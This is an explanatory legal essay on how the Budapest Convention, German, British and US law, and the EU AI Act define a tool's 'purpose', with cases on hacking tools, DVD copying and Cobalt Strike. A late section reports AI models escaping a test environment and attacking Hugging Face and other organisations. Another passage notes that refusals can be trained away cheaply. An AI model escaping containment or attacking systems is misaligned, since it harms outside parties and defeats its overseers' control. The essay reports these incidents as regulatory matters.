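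The drafters thought "specifically" was narrower than "primarily", the opposite of how the American delegation had used it in the talks on blinding lasers.

The word "adapted" has no counterpart in Protocol III. It matters more for software than it would for artillery shells, because almost anyone with the source code can change what a program does. For example, a help desk may use a program to control an employee's computer. If someone rewrites that program to hide from the employee, the new version may have a criminal purpose that the original lacked.

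Under Article 6, a person who makes or sells a program that meets the design test commits an offence only if they also intend someone to use it for one of the listed crimes. The Explanatory Report says that this must be direct intent, so knowing that some buyers may misuse the program is not enough. A separate paragraph excludes tools for "authorised testing or protection" of a computer system, and the report mentions "cracking-devices" that companies build to test their own products. A prosecutor therefore has to prove both the program's design purpose and the person's intent, so a mistake about the program's purpose does less harm than it would under a rule that relied on design alone.

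For passwords, Article 6 tests only intent and not design, since nobody designs a password to commit a crime. The convention also lets members opt out of most of Article 6, but they must still punish people who sell or distribute passwords for criminal use. A state can therefore join without having any offence for hacking software.

The United Nations has since adopted its own treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). Article 11 keeps "designed or adapted primarily", the intent requirement, the exception for authorised testing and the right to opt out. It adds "obtaining" a tool to the list of acts and drops a sentence that let states require a person to possess several tools before the offence applied. The treaty needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to UNODC, the UN crime office. Seventy-one states and the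 European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but in April 2026 Viet Nam became only the third state to ratify it, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime*.

### Germany: suitable for crime or meant for it

Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code as section 202c, which took effect in August 2007. The section punishes anyone who prepares a computer break-in or an interception by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. It does not contain the word "primarily". When the government introduced the bill, it explained that crime only had to be one of a program's objective purposes, a test similar to the "one of" clause in the laser protocol. The upper house objected that the offence was very broad, and the government replied that it did not cover dual-use tools. Parliament's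 legal affairs committee then said the section should be read like Article 6, as covering only programs designed mainly for crime, so the official explanations supported two different tests before the law took effect.

Security professionals were not reassured. *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte, reports that in September 2007 the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security agency for promoting John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

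Three people also challenged the section before Germany's constitutional court. The first managed a penetration-testing company, which clients paid to try to break into their systems. His staff used both dual-use tools and malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. The second was a computing professor in Berlin who gave his students nmap and similar programs, and knew that a few had used such programs to get into other people's computers. The third was a Linux user who had nmap on his machine. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that nobody can assign a program one clear purpose, because its purpose always depends on the situation in which someone uses it.

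In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to hear the complaints because section 202c did not apply to what the three complainants were doing. The court held that a program does not have crime as its purpose merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Someone must have written or modified the program intending it for crime, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program itself or in sales methods and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. The court left the details to the ordinary criminal courts.

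The court's test answers the Chaos Computer Club better than it may seem. The court located the purpose in the author's mind, without claiming that programs have natural purposes, and required evidence that an outsider could check, so an author can't escape simply by declaring good intentions. The test is weak when a program has an anonymous author, no telling features and no advertising. In the penetration tester's case, the court was willing to infer a criminal purpose from the malicious programs' origin and distribution. An outsider would struggle to find any comparable sign in an AI model that had learned to find software flaws along with many other skills.

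The decision also shows why a law may need both a design test and an intent requirement. Most German commentators thought that section 202c required only conditional intent, meaning that a person expects a crime and accepts it. On that view, the professor faced some legal risk because he knew what a few students did and kept teaching. The design test protected him, since nmap was not a criminal program. It could not protect the penetration tester, who probably possessed criminal programs. He lacked criminal intent, however, because his clients had agreed to the tests.

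The Register (2009), a technology news site, judged that the German law had created legal uncertainty without reducing the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else. A national law probably could not have reduced it much, since Germans could download the same tools from abroad.

### Britain: a law without a design test

Britain adopted a scope nearly as wide as the one the Budapest drafters had rejected. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to "any article", including any program or data. It is an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used in a computer crime. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way, even if the supplier does not want any crime to happen.

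Someone who puts nmap on a public website can be quite sure that a few of the people who download it are criminals. Whether that makes criminal use "likely" depends on whether the word applies to each copy or to all of them together. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the University of Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, says the Home Office suggested a 50% test while the bill was going through Parliament. The later guidance for prosecutors did not mention 50%.

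The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Computer Misuse Act* gives prosecutors five questions to ask about an article. One is whether someone developed it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence. This wording combines two of the standards that the Budapest drafters had separated, since a primary purpose need not be the sole one. The other questions are whether the article is on wide commercial sale through legitimate channels, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, whether it has a large installed base, and how the criminal use compares with the original intended purpose.

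So a program's design purpose counted again as evidence, alongside evidence about its market. The market questions work well for established software but badly for a new free program, which has no sales or users on the day of its release, however honest its author is. A reader of the Cambridge blog made this point in one of the first few comments.

The Crown Prosecution Service gives more useful advice when it tells prosecutors to consider what thought a supplier gave to who would use the tool, and whether the supplier sent it to "a closed and vetted list" of security professionals or posted it openly. Courts can check how a tool was distributed, which is also something the supplier can control. But much security software is free and open to anyone, so a general standard based on distribution would catch much ordinary practice.

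Guidance also does not bind the courts. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that only a change in the law could reassure researchers. The government announced changes in May 2026, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, reported that the new defence would cover only researchers who scan systems connected to the internet. These researchers would have to be British nationals, hold an accreditation that about 300 people have, run the tests themselves and stop as soon as they found a flaw. The plans did not address tests by AI agents. A defence limited to scanning would also not protect someone who writes and publishes a tool, which is the case that worried people about section 3A.

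### Three ways to fail under American copyright law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, protects the digital locks that publishers put on films, music and software. Besides forbidding people to circumvent locks that control access to a work, it forbids them to supply tools for circumventing access controls or copy controls. A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

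- Someone designed or produced it primarily to circumvent the lock.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

Each test catches cases the others could miss. A company that claims an innocent design still has to show that its product has a real market for something other than breaking copy protection, and even with such a market, it can't advertise the product for that use. Protocol III has only a design test.

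The ban also covers any "part" of a product, which makes it harder to avoid the design test by adding other functions. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), the seller of a program for copying DVDs argued that the program did other things as well. A federal judge in California ruled against the seller because part of the software existed to get past the discs' encryption. Applied to munitions, this approach would judge an explosive shell's added incendiary charge separately from the rest of the shell, making the exemption for combined effects much narrower.

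Section 1201's exception for security testing protects only tools made for the "sole purpose" of authorised tests, so a program with two uses may not qualify. The Budapest drafters had refused to use this narrowest possible purpose test to decide whom their rule covers, but the legislators who wrote Section 1201 used it to decide who is exempt.

### What the judge looked at in RealNetworks

In September 2008 RealNetworks began selling RealDVD, software that copied a film from a DVD to a computer's hard drive so that the owner could watch it without the disc. The film studios and the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the encryption on DVDs, went to court, and a judge halted sales within days. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal court in San Francisco, found that the studios were likely to win and extended the halt with a preliminary injunction.

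The encryption system, called CSS, scrambles the film and stores the keys on a part of the disc that ordinary copying does not reproduce. A DVD drive releases the keys only after it and the player have confirmed that both are licensed. RealNetworks had a licence and argued that RealDVD did not break the copy protection. The software left the film scrambled and added a second layer of encryption so that customers could not share copies.

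The judge looked at what happened when someone played the saved copy. The checks between disc, drive and player no longer took place because there was no disc. She interpreted the licence as requiring the disc to be in the drive during playback, so it did not authorise what RealDVD did. An engineer could establish this part of the case by running the program, without evidence about anyone's state of mind.

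Development records mattered more for two additional protection systems, ARccOS and RipGuard, which put deliberately faulty data on a disc to disrupt copying software. The evidence showed that the company's engineers knew the systems were meant to prevent copying and had worked on getting past them, although the company disputed that the systems legally counted as protection measures. Internal documents of this kind are probably the best evidence of design purpose. Arms investigators hardly ever see the equivalent for an artillery shell, and software buyers never see it for a program. The studios got them only because American civil procedure requires parties to hand over relevant documents.

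RealNetworks also argued that its customers were copying for a good reason, to back up films they owned. Judge Patel accepted that a private backup might well be lawful fair use, but held that Congress had still banned the tool for making it. The company settled in 2010, permanently stopped selling RealDVD and paid $4.5 million towards the other side's legal costs.

An earlier case made the same distinction more clearly. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants had published DeCSS, a program that unscrambles DVDs encrypted with CSS, and said that its developers wanted to make a DVD player for Linux computers. Judge Lewis Kaplan held that this motive was immaterial because the program's function was to decrypt CSS.

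American judges found the purpose of a program much easier to identify than German experts thought possible because section 1201 names a technical act, circumventing a lock, while Article 6 of the Budapest Convention names a crime. Someone can usually tell from the code whether a program is built to circumvent a lock. But a break-in takes the same technical steps whether or not the computer's owner has agreed to it, so the code often can't show which the author intended. Section 1201 also depends on permission, because it defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority, but studios almost never authorise people to unlock their films, whereas companies routinely pay for penetration tests.

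A drafter can therefore make a purpose test much easier to apply by naming a function, but the rule then covers everyone who needs that function for a lawful reason, including RealDVD's customers. Naming a function also does not settle which function is primary when a product has two, which is also the problem with phosphorus shells.

### Sony and Grokster: the product and the seller

Section 1201 applies only to tools that break locks. American courts developed a more lenient rule for other copying technology, starting with a case about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Film studios sued Sony because buyers used the machine to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

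The evidence concerned how viewers used the recorder. Surveys showed that most owners recorded a programme in order to watch it later, which the majority of the court considered fair use. Some broadcasters and sports leagues did not object to home recording, and Fred Rogers, who presented a well-known children's programme, testified that he was glad for families to record it. The court did not need to decide what Sony had mainly designed the recorder to do, or whether lawful copies outnumbered unlawful ones.

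If one substantial lawful use is enough to exempt a technology, nearly everything dual-use is exempt, including phosphorus smoke shells and tanks of chlorine. The rule makes sense for video recorders because wrongly allowing them costs a studio some revenue, while a ban would have deprived millions of people of a useful machine. It makes less sense as the harm from each misuse grows, because the exemption applies whether misuse results in a pirated film or a catastrophe.

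In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, invoked the Sony rule to defend giving away software that let users exchange files directly between their computers. The software had lawful uses, but a study for the studios suggested that nearly 90% of the files available were copyrighted works. The lower courts ruled for the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement.

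The court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that courts had shut down for infringement. Neither had tried to develop filters to reduce infringement. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. The court added that a missing filter would not by itself make a company liable if its product had substantial lawful uses. Otherwise, a duty to build in safeguards would have replaced the Sony rule.

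Under *Grokster*, liability depends on the seller's conduct and does not determine the software's legal status. Another company could have distributed an identical program without the promotion and not been liable. This approach is fairer to honest developers than a ban on the program, and it avoids the question of what the program is for, but it also leaves the program available after the liable seller has gone. The Bundesverfassungsgericht cited a commentator who had pointed to American case law as a parallel when it accepted advertising as a sign of a program's purpose, but it used the advertising to classify the program rather than to judge the seller's conduct.

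### When criminals adopt a penetration-testing tool

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program on sale since 2012, imitates a skilled attacker so that companies can test their defences. Its central component, Beacon, runs quietly on a computer that the tester has broken into, carries out commands and helps the tester reach other machines. Ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment, have also used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike for years.

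Under the Budapest wording, Cobalt Strike is lawful however many gangs use it, because its makers designed it mainly for authorised tests. A gang that rewrites a copy to avoid detection has probably "adapted" it for crime. A pirate who only removes the licence check is a harder case, since the program does the same things as before. The German test gives similar results. In both systems the gang members are guilty of the break-ins anyway, so the tool offence mainly matters for people who supply the gangs.

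The British rule could in theory apply to an honest distributor. As reports of abuse accumulate, someone who posts copies openly will find it harder to deny believing that criminals are likely to use them. Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, vets customers before selling to them, which would count strongly in its favour under the prosecutors' guidance. Under *Sony*, the program's many lawful uses would protect Fortra, and under *Grokster* the company would be liable only if it sought criminals as customers.

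A law modelled on section 1201 would threaten Cobalt Strike the most. If it banned tools designed primarily to control a computer without its user noticing, Beacon would fit the description exactly, and every penetration tester would need an exemption. The test of "limited commercially significant" use would probably spare the program for now, because companies pay a lot for it. But if honest customers moved to a rival product and only criminals remained, Cobalt Strike could become illegal to sell even if its code stayed the same. A test that can change with the market follows the danger better than a fixed design test does, but no maker could know in advance when its product would become illegal.

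*R v Mudd*, summarised by the Crown Prosecution Service, is an easier case. A teenager wrote and sold a program that flooded websites with traffic to knock them offline, and it was used in 1.7 million attacks. He called it Titanium Stresser, as if customers would use it to test how much traffic their own sites could bear. Only the name suggested testing, and any of the kinds of evidence that courts used in the copyright cases would have shown the program's real purpose. Cobalt Strike really was designed for its stated purpose, so better evidence of design would not help against the gangs that use it.

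Companies and police have acted against criminal use of Cobalt Strike without anyone having to decide what the program was primarily designed to do. In 2023 Fortra and Microsoft obtained an American court order against servers that ran pirated copies, relying partly on copyright in their own code. The following year an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of the program and got 593 taken down.

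## The EU AI Act: from intended purpose to general-purpose models

In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a machine that records electrical signals from the brain was a medical device. Its seller, BioSemi, had not certified it as one and said it was not meant for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, wanted the sales stopped. The court held that such a machine is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if it measures the same signals as a hospital's equipment.

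The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act also classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which it defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

Protocol III does not specify who decides a munition's purpose or on what evidence. Under the AI Act, the supplier decides a product's purpose, and the supplier's own instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence. A company should therefore not be able to promote a product for one use and disclaim that use in the small print.

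The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. It treated a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or if its intended purpose appeared on a list in Annex III. The list included marking exams, judging creditworthiness and screening job applications. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, document how the system worked, make human oversight possible and assess the system before selling it. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, would only have to make sure people were told that they were dealing with a machine, and providers of most other systems would have no new duties.

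It makes sense to sort software by its intended purpose because a program that ranks films is harmless, but much the same program can keep someone from getting a job if it ranks applicants. *Artificial intelligence act*, an EU briefing on the proposal, describes the proposal's focus as "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks".

### Why a model without a declared use escaped

OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text, since 2020. If a developer had sold a similar model under the 2021 proposal, with a manual that explained only how to send it text and get text back, a regulator would have compared that declared purpose with the list in Annex III. The list had entries for exams and job applications but none for producing text, so the model would not have been high-risk, whatever else it could do.

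Suppose a small firm built a tool for screening job applicants on top of the model and advertised it to employers. Screening applicants was on the list, so the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have all of a provider's duties. It would have to check for bias in training data it had never seen. The developer, which knew the most about the model, would have the fewest obligations and would not have to show the firm the data.

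### Repairs before and after ChatGPT

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, links the addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. That spread only partly explains the addition, because member state governments were already working on the problem a year before ChatGPT was released.

EU legislators' first attempt to address general-purpose systems confirmed the gap in the Act's coverage. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text that the Slovenian presidency circulated on 29 November 2021, added an article on these systems. Under that article, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and anyone who put it to a regulated use would count as its provider.

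France, which held the presidency next, moved in the opposite direction. Under the Council's final position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, a general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would work out later. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system.

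Even this text defined a general-purpose system by its provider's intentions, as one intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as recognising images, answering questions or translating.

Some critics feared that the change would burden harmless models. The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that the definition could cover a simple image-recognition model, and that no developer could analyse the risks of every way a customer might use a large model. They were right about the Council's wording, since recognising images is a general function even if a model does nothing else. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, but that people could use its abilities in high-risk ways.

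Other critics had the opposite worry, that developers would disclaim the risky uses. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and more than 50 experts warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal notice. The Council meant its good-faith condition to prevent this. But almost any developer of a capable chatbot has reason to expect some misuse, so the condition might have made the exclusion useless to the companies most likely to want it.

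OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers adopted their position. Millions of people were soon using a product with no single purpose, and the European Parliament rewrote its own text in response. Its position of 14 June 2023 put duties on developers of "foundation models", which it described as trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output". This definition was in effect a design-purpose test for models designed to have no particular purpose. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, even if no one had built a high-risk product on the model.

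Executives of more than 150 companies, including Siemens and Airbus, protested that Parliament's rules would damage European competitiveness. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, arguing that the risk lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology. The 2021 proposal used the same reasoning. It is convincing for a hiring tool, where the harm comes from how a particular employer uses it, but weaker for a model that can help many unknown users break into computers, because that harm can occur without any regulated application.

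Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that imposed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable. The Act became law in 2024.

### Systems by purpose, models by generality

The final Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained core, and the system is the product people use, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The Act still classifies systems by intended purpose. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

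The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to make of the system. This goes further than Protocol III, under which the burns from a smoke shell have no legal consequence. But foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. If a provider intends its product only for drafting letters, this duty doesn't apply, even if some customers will obviously use the product to choose staff.

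The Act applies a different test to models, defining a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because "displays" refers to what the model can do rather than what its developer intended, a model trained only to write program code would still qualify if it could also translate, summarise and give legal advice. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

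Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

This standard compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of setting a capability threshold for a particular hazard, such as finding exploitable software flaws. As the leading models improve, an older model could in principle fall below the standard while remaining just as useful to an intruder. The general-purpose requirement also excludes specialised models, so it would not cover a model that could only design toxins, even though such a model would be dangerous.

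The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which avoids a dispute about capability in every case. Developers can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (text fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and slightly more training data needs about 3.8 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

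A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training computation, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a large market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt the process by issuing an alert if a simple majority of its members agree, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

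These criteria reduce the risk of using the compute threshold as a proxy. If a developer trains a very capable model with less compute than the threshold, the Commission can still designate it. The Commission would have to notice the model first, though, and the developer would have much less reason to notify anyone.

### The guidance of July 2025

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission gave a rule of thumb on 18 July 2025. It will generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk and roughly matches a model with a billion parameters trained on a very large data set.

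The rule of thumb addresses much of the fear that the rules would cover harmless models. A simple image classifier doesn't generate content, and a small chatbot falls below the compute threshold. The guidance also makes exceptions for models that meet the threshold but perform only one task. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech produces text, but it is not general-purpose because transcription is a narrow task. Such a model falls outside the rules because it is narrow, though the developer's purpose may explain why it is narrow.

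Many companies adapt models built by others, and it would have been excessive to treat them all as model developers. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in limited circumstances. The guidance generally sets the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. Few companies that train a chatbot on their own documents will come near that.

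But a threshold of a third of the computation is a weak proxy for a change in risk. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny amount of further training, far below the threshold, and make the model much more dangerous to release.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot based on a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The terms of use forbid using it for recruitment, and the advertising mentions only letters, summaries and translation. A supermarket chain subscribes and has the chatbot rank 2,000 applications for a management scheme. Managers interview the top 50.

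Because of the model's abilities, the developer owes all the duties for a model with systemic risk, regardless of the terms. Those duties concern large-scale harms, so they probably do little for an applicant whom the chatbot marks down unfairly. The chatbot as sold has no listed purpose, so it is not high-risk.

The supermarket's use is on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which sets out the Act's rules on shared responsibility, treats anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk as its provider, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems. The supermarket would therefore have to manage the risks, document the system and assess it before using it. Listed systems that do only minor preparatory work are exempt unless they profile people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance almost certainly counts as profiling.

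The word "modify" is difficult to apply here, because the intended purpose is by definition the use that the provider intends, and the supermarket has not changed the developer's documents. Read literally, the word might not cover a customer who ignores the terms. But the article would then hardly ever apply to customers who misuse a finished chatbot, so the better reading is that the supermarket gave the system a new purpose when it set it up to rank applicants. A standing set of instructions for scoring applicants would be good evidence of that, while a manager who pastes in three CVs one afternoon is a harder case. In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, was still preparing guidelines on these responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

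Normally the developer would have to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The developer owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A ban on recruitment use probably meets that condition here, but a general warning to use the product responsibly should not.

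The supermarket has the duties but no right under this rule to the help it needs to perform them. A supermarket that obeys the law will probably give up on the chatbot and buy a tool made for recruitment, which is a sensible result. If it ignores the law, the developer can cite its terms in its defence, so the fear about disclaimers was partly justified. Because the final article has no equivalent of the Council's good-faith condition, the developer keeps this protection even if it knows that many customers use the chatbot to rank applicants.

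Two other rules reduce the problem. The Act's duties on general-purpose models require a developer to inform companies that build on its model about the model's abilities and limits, regardless of the developer's terms for the finished chatbot. Article 25 requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It is unclear how this would work when a supplier has forbidden the high-risk use, since that supplier would be unlikely to sign an agreement to support it.

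The developer's advertising matters too. If its website carried a story about a happy customer who used the chatbot to shortlist staff, recruitment would arguably be part of the intended purpose despite the terms, and the developer would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

Article 25 treats the chatbot more as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine, according to the user's purpose, than as Protocol III treats a smoke shell, according to its design purpose. It has the same weakness as the rule on chlorine, which is that someone has to find out what the user is doing. In the supermarket's case this is difficult because rejected applicants seldom know how an employer ranked them.

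### What applies in December 2026

The supermarket has no duties under these provisions yet. A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules on many high-risk systems were due to apply. The Commission had wanted to delay those rules until technical standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which give companies a known deadline.

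| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems listed by use, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

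The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* lists the new dates. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A ninth prohibition, on tools that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, are in force. The high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal do not apply until December 2027, so until then a rejected applicant has to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

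### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

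Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and no one has to decide what a model is for to answer any of these questions.

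The first serious dispute arose from incidents in testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations. At a briefing in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

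OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

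Whether the Act covers these incidents is uncertain. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

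The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. Hugging Face is a real company, but nobody intended the models to attack it, so the exception fits badly. This brings back the old purpose test, which here excludes the accident that regulators most want to examine. The Commission's argument is probably stronger where the developer later sold the same model in Europe, because the developer's risk assessment should then have covered how the model behaved in testing. It is weakest for a model that was never released and left the laboratory only by breaking out.

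A developer can no longer avoid the rules on models by describing its product as harmless, but the Commission still relies largely on the developer to report how much computation the training used and what the tests found. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked for the means to check this information. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that those 40 work on safety.

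## Image and voice generators: banning tools built for abuse

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. Its sellers usually advertise it for this use, so its purpose is clear without inspecting the code. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, called such products "systems designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people", according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

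A design-purpose test covers these apps as easily as Protocol III covers napalm. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a much harder case. People use it to answer questions, write programs and edit pictures, but over eleven days around New Year 2026 it also produced an enormous number of sexualised images. Britain was already planning to ban nudification apps, and the EU soon followed. Both had to decide whether a ban on tools built for abuse should cover a product with many other uses.

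### The British offence for child-abuse image generators

Britain legislated first against tools for making sexual images of children. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. The offence also covers possessing, supplying or offering a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" can be a program, data or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. Suppliers have a defence if they did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. Section 72 was not yet in force in July 2026.

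In a November 2025 Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government described a gap in the law for "fine-tuned models", which someone has trained further for a special task. As in the Budapest Convention, the word "adapt" extends the offence to people who alter an existing tool. The developer of an ordinary image model did not make it for abuse, but someone who alters a copy for that purpose commits an offence, and so does anyone who knowingly passes the copy on.

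The section does much less about mainstream models that offenders misuse without modifying them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* records that as early as March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports child abuse images, discovered offenders sharing guidance on misusing one mainstream image model.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, complained that ministers had narrowed her original proposal until it covered only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse. She was right that the section leaves out general-purpose products, but "exclusively" overstates how narrow it is. The section contains neither that word nor "primarily", and a model altered for abuse is illegal even if it can still draw landscapes.

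Kidron's amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required online services, including providers of large language models, to assess how likely people were to use them to create such images. Providers that found a risk would have had to report it and agree to reduce it. Ministers replied that this would duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on illegal content online, and that they were about to bring more chatbots under that Act. Kidron answered that officials had told her the chatbot plan would not cover other generative models. The Lords rejected her amendment on 2 March 2026 by 145 votes to 121, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

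### What Grok produced

In December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let users of his social network X edit pictures with Grok. Users soon asked Grok to undress or degrade real people, and it posted the results. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, told the House of Commons on 12 January that the images included women in bikinis, tied up and covered in blood. She added that the Internet Watch Foundation had reported criminal images of children as young as 11 (debate in Westminster Brief, *Social Media*, 2026).

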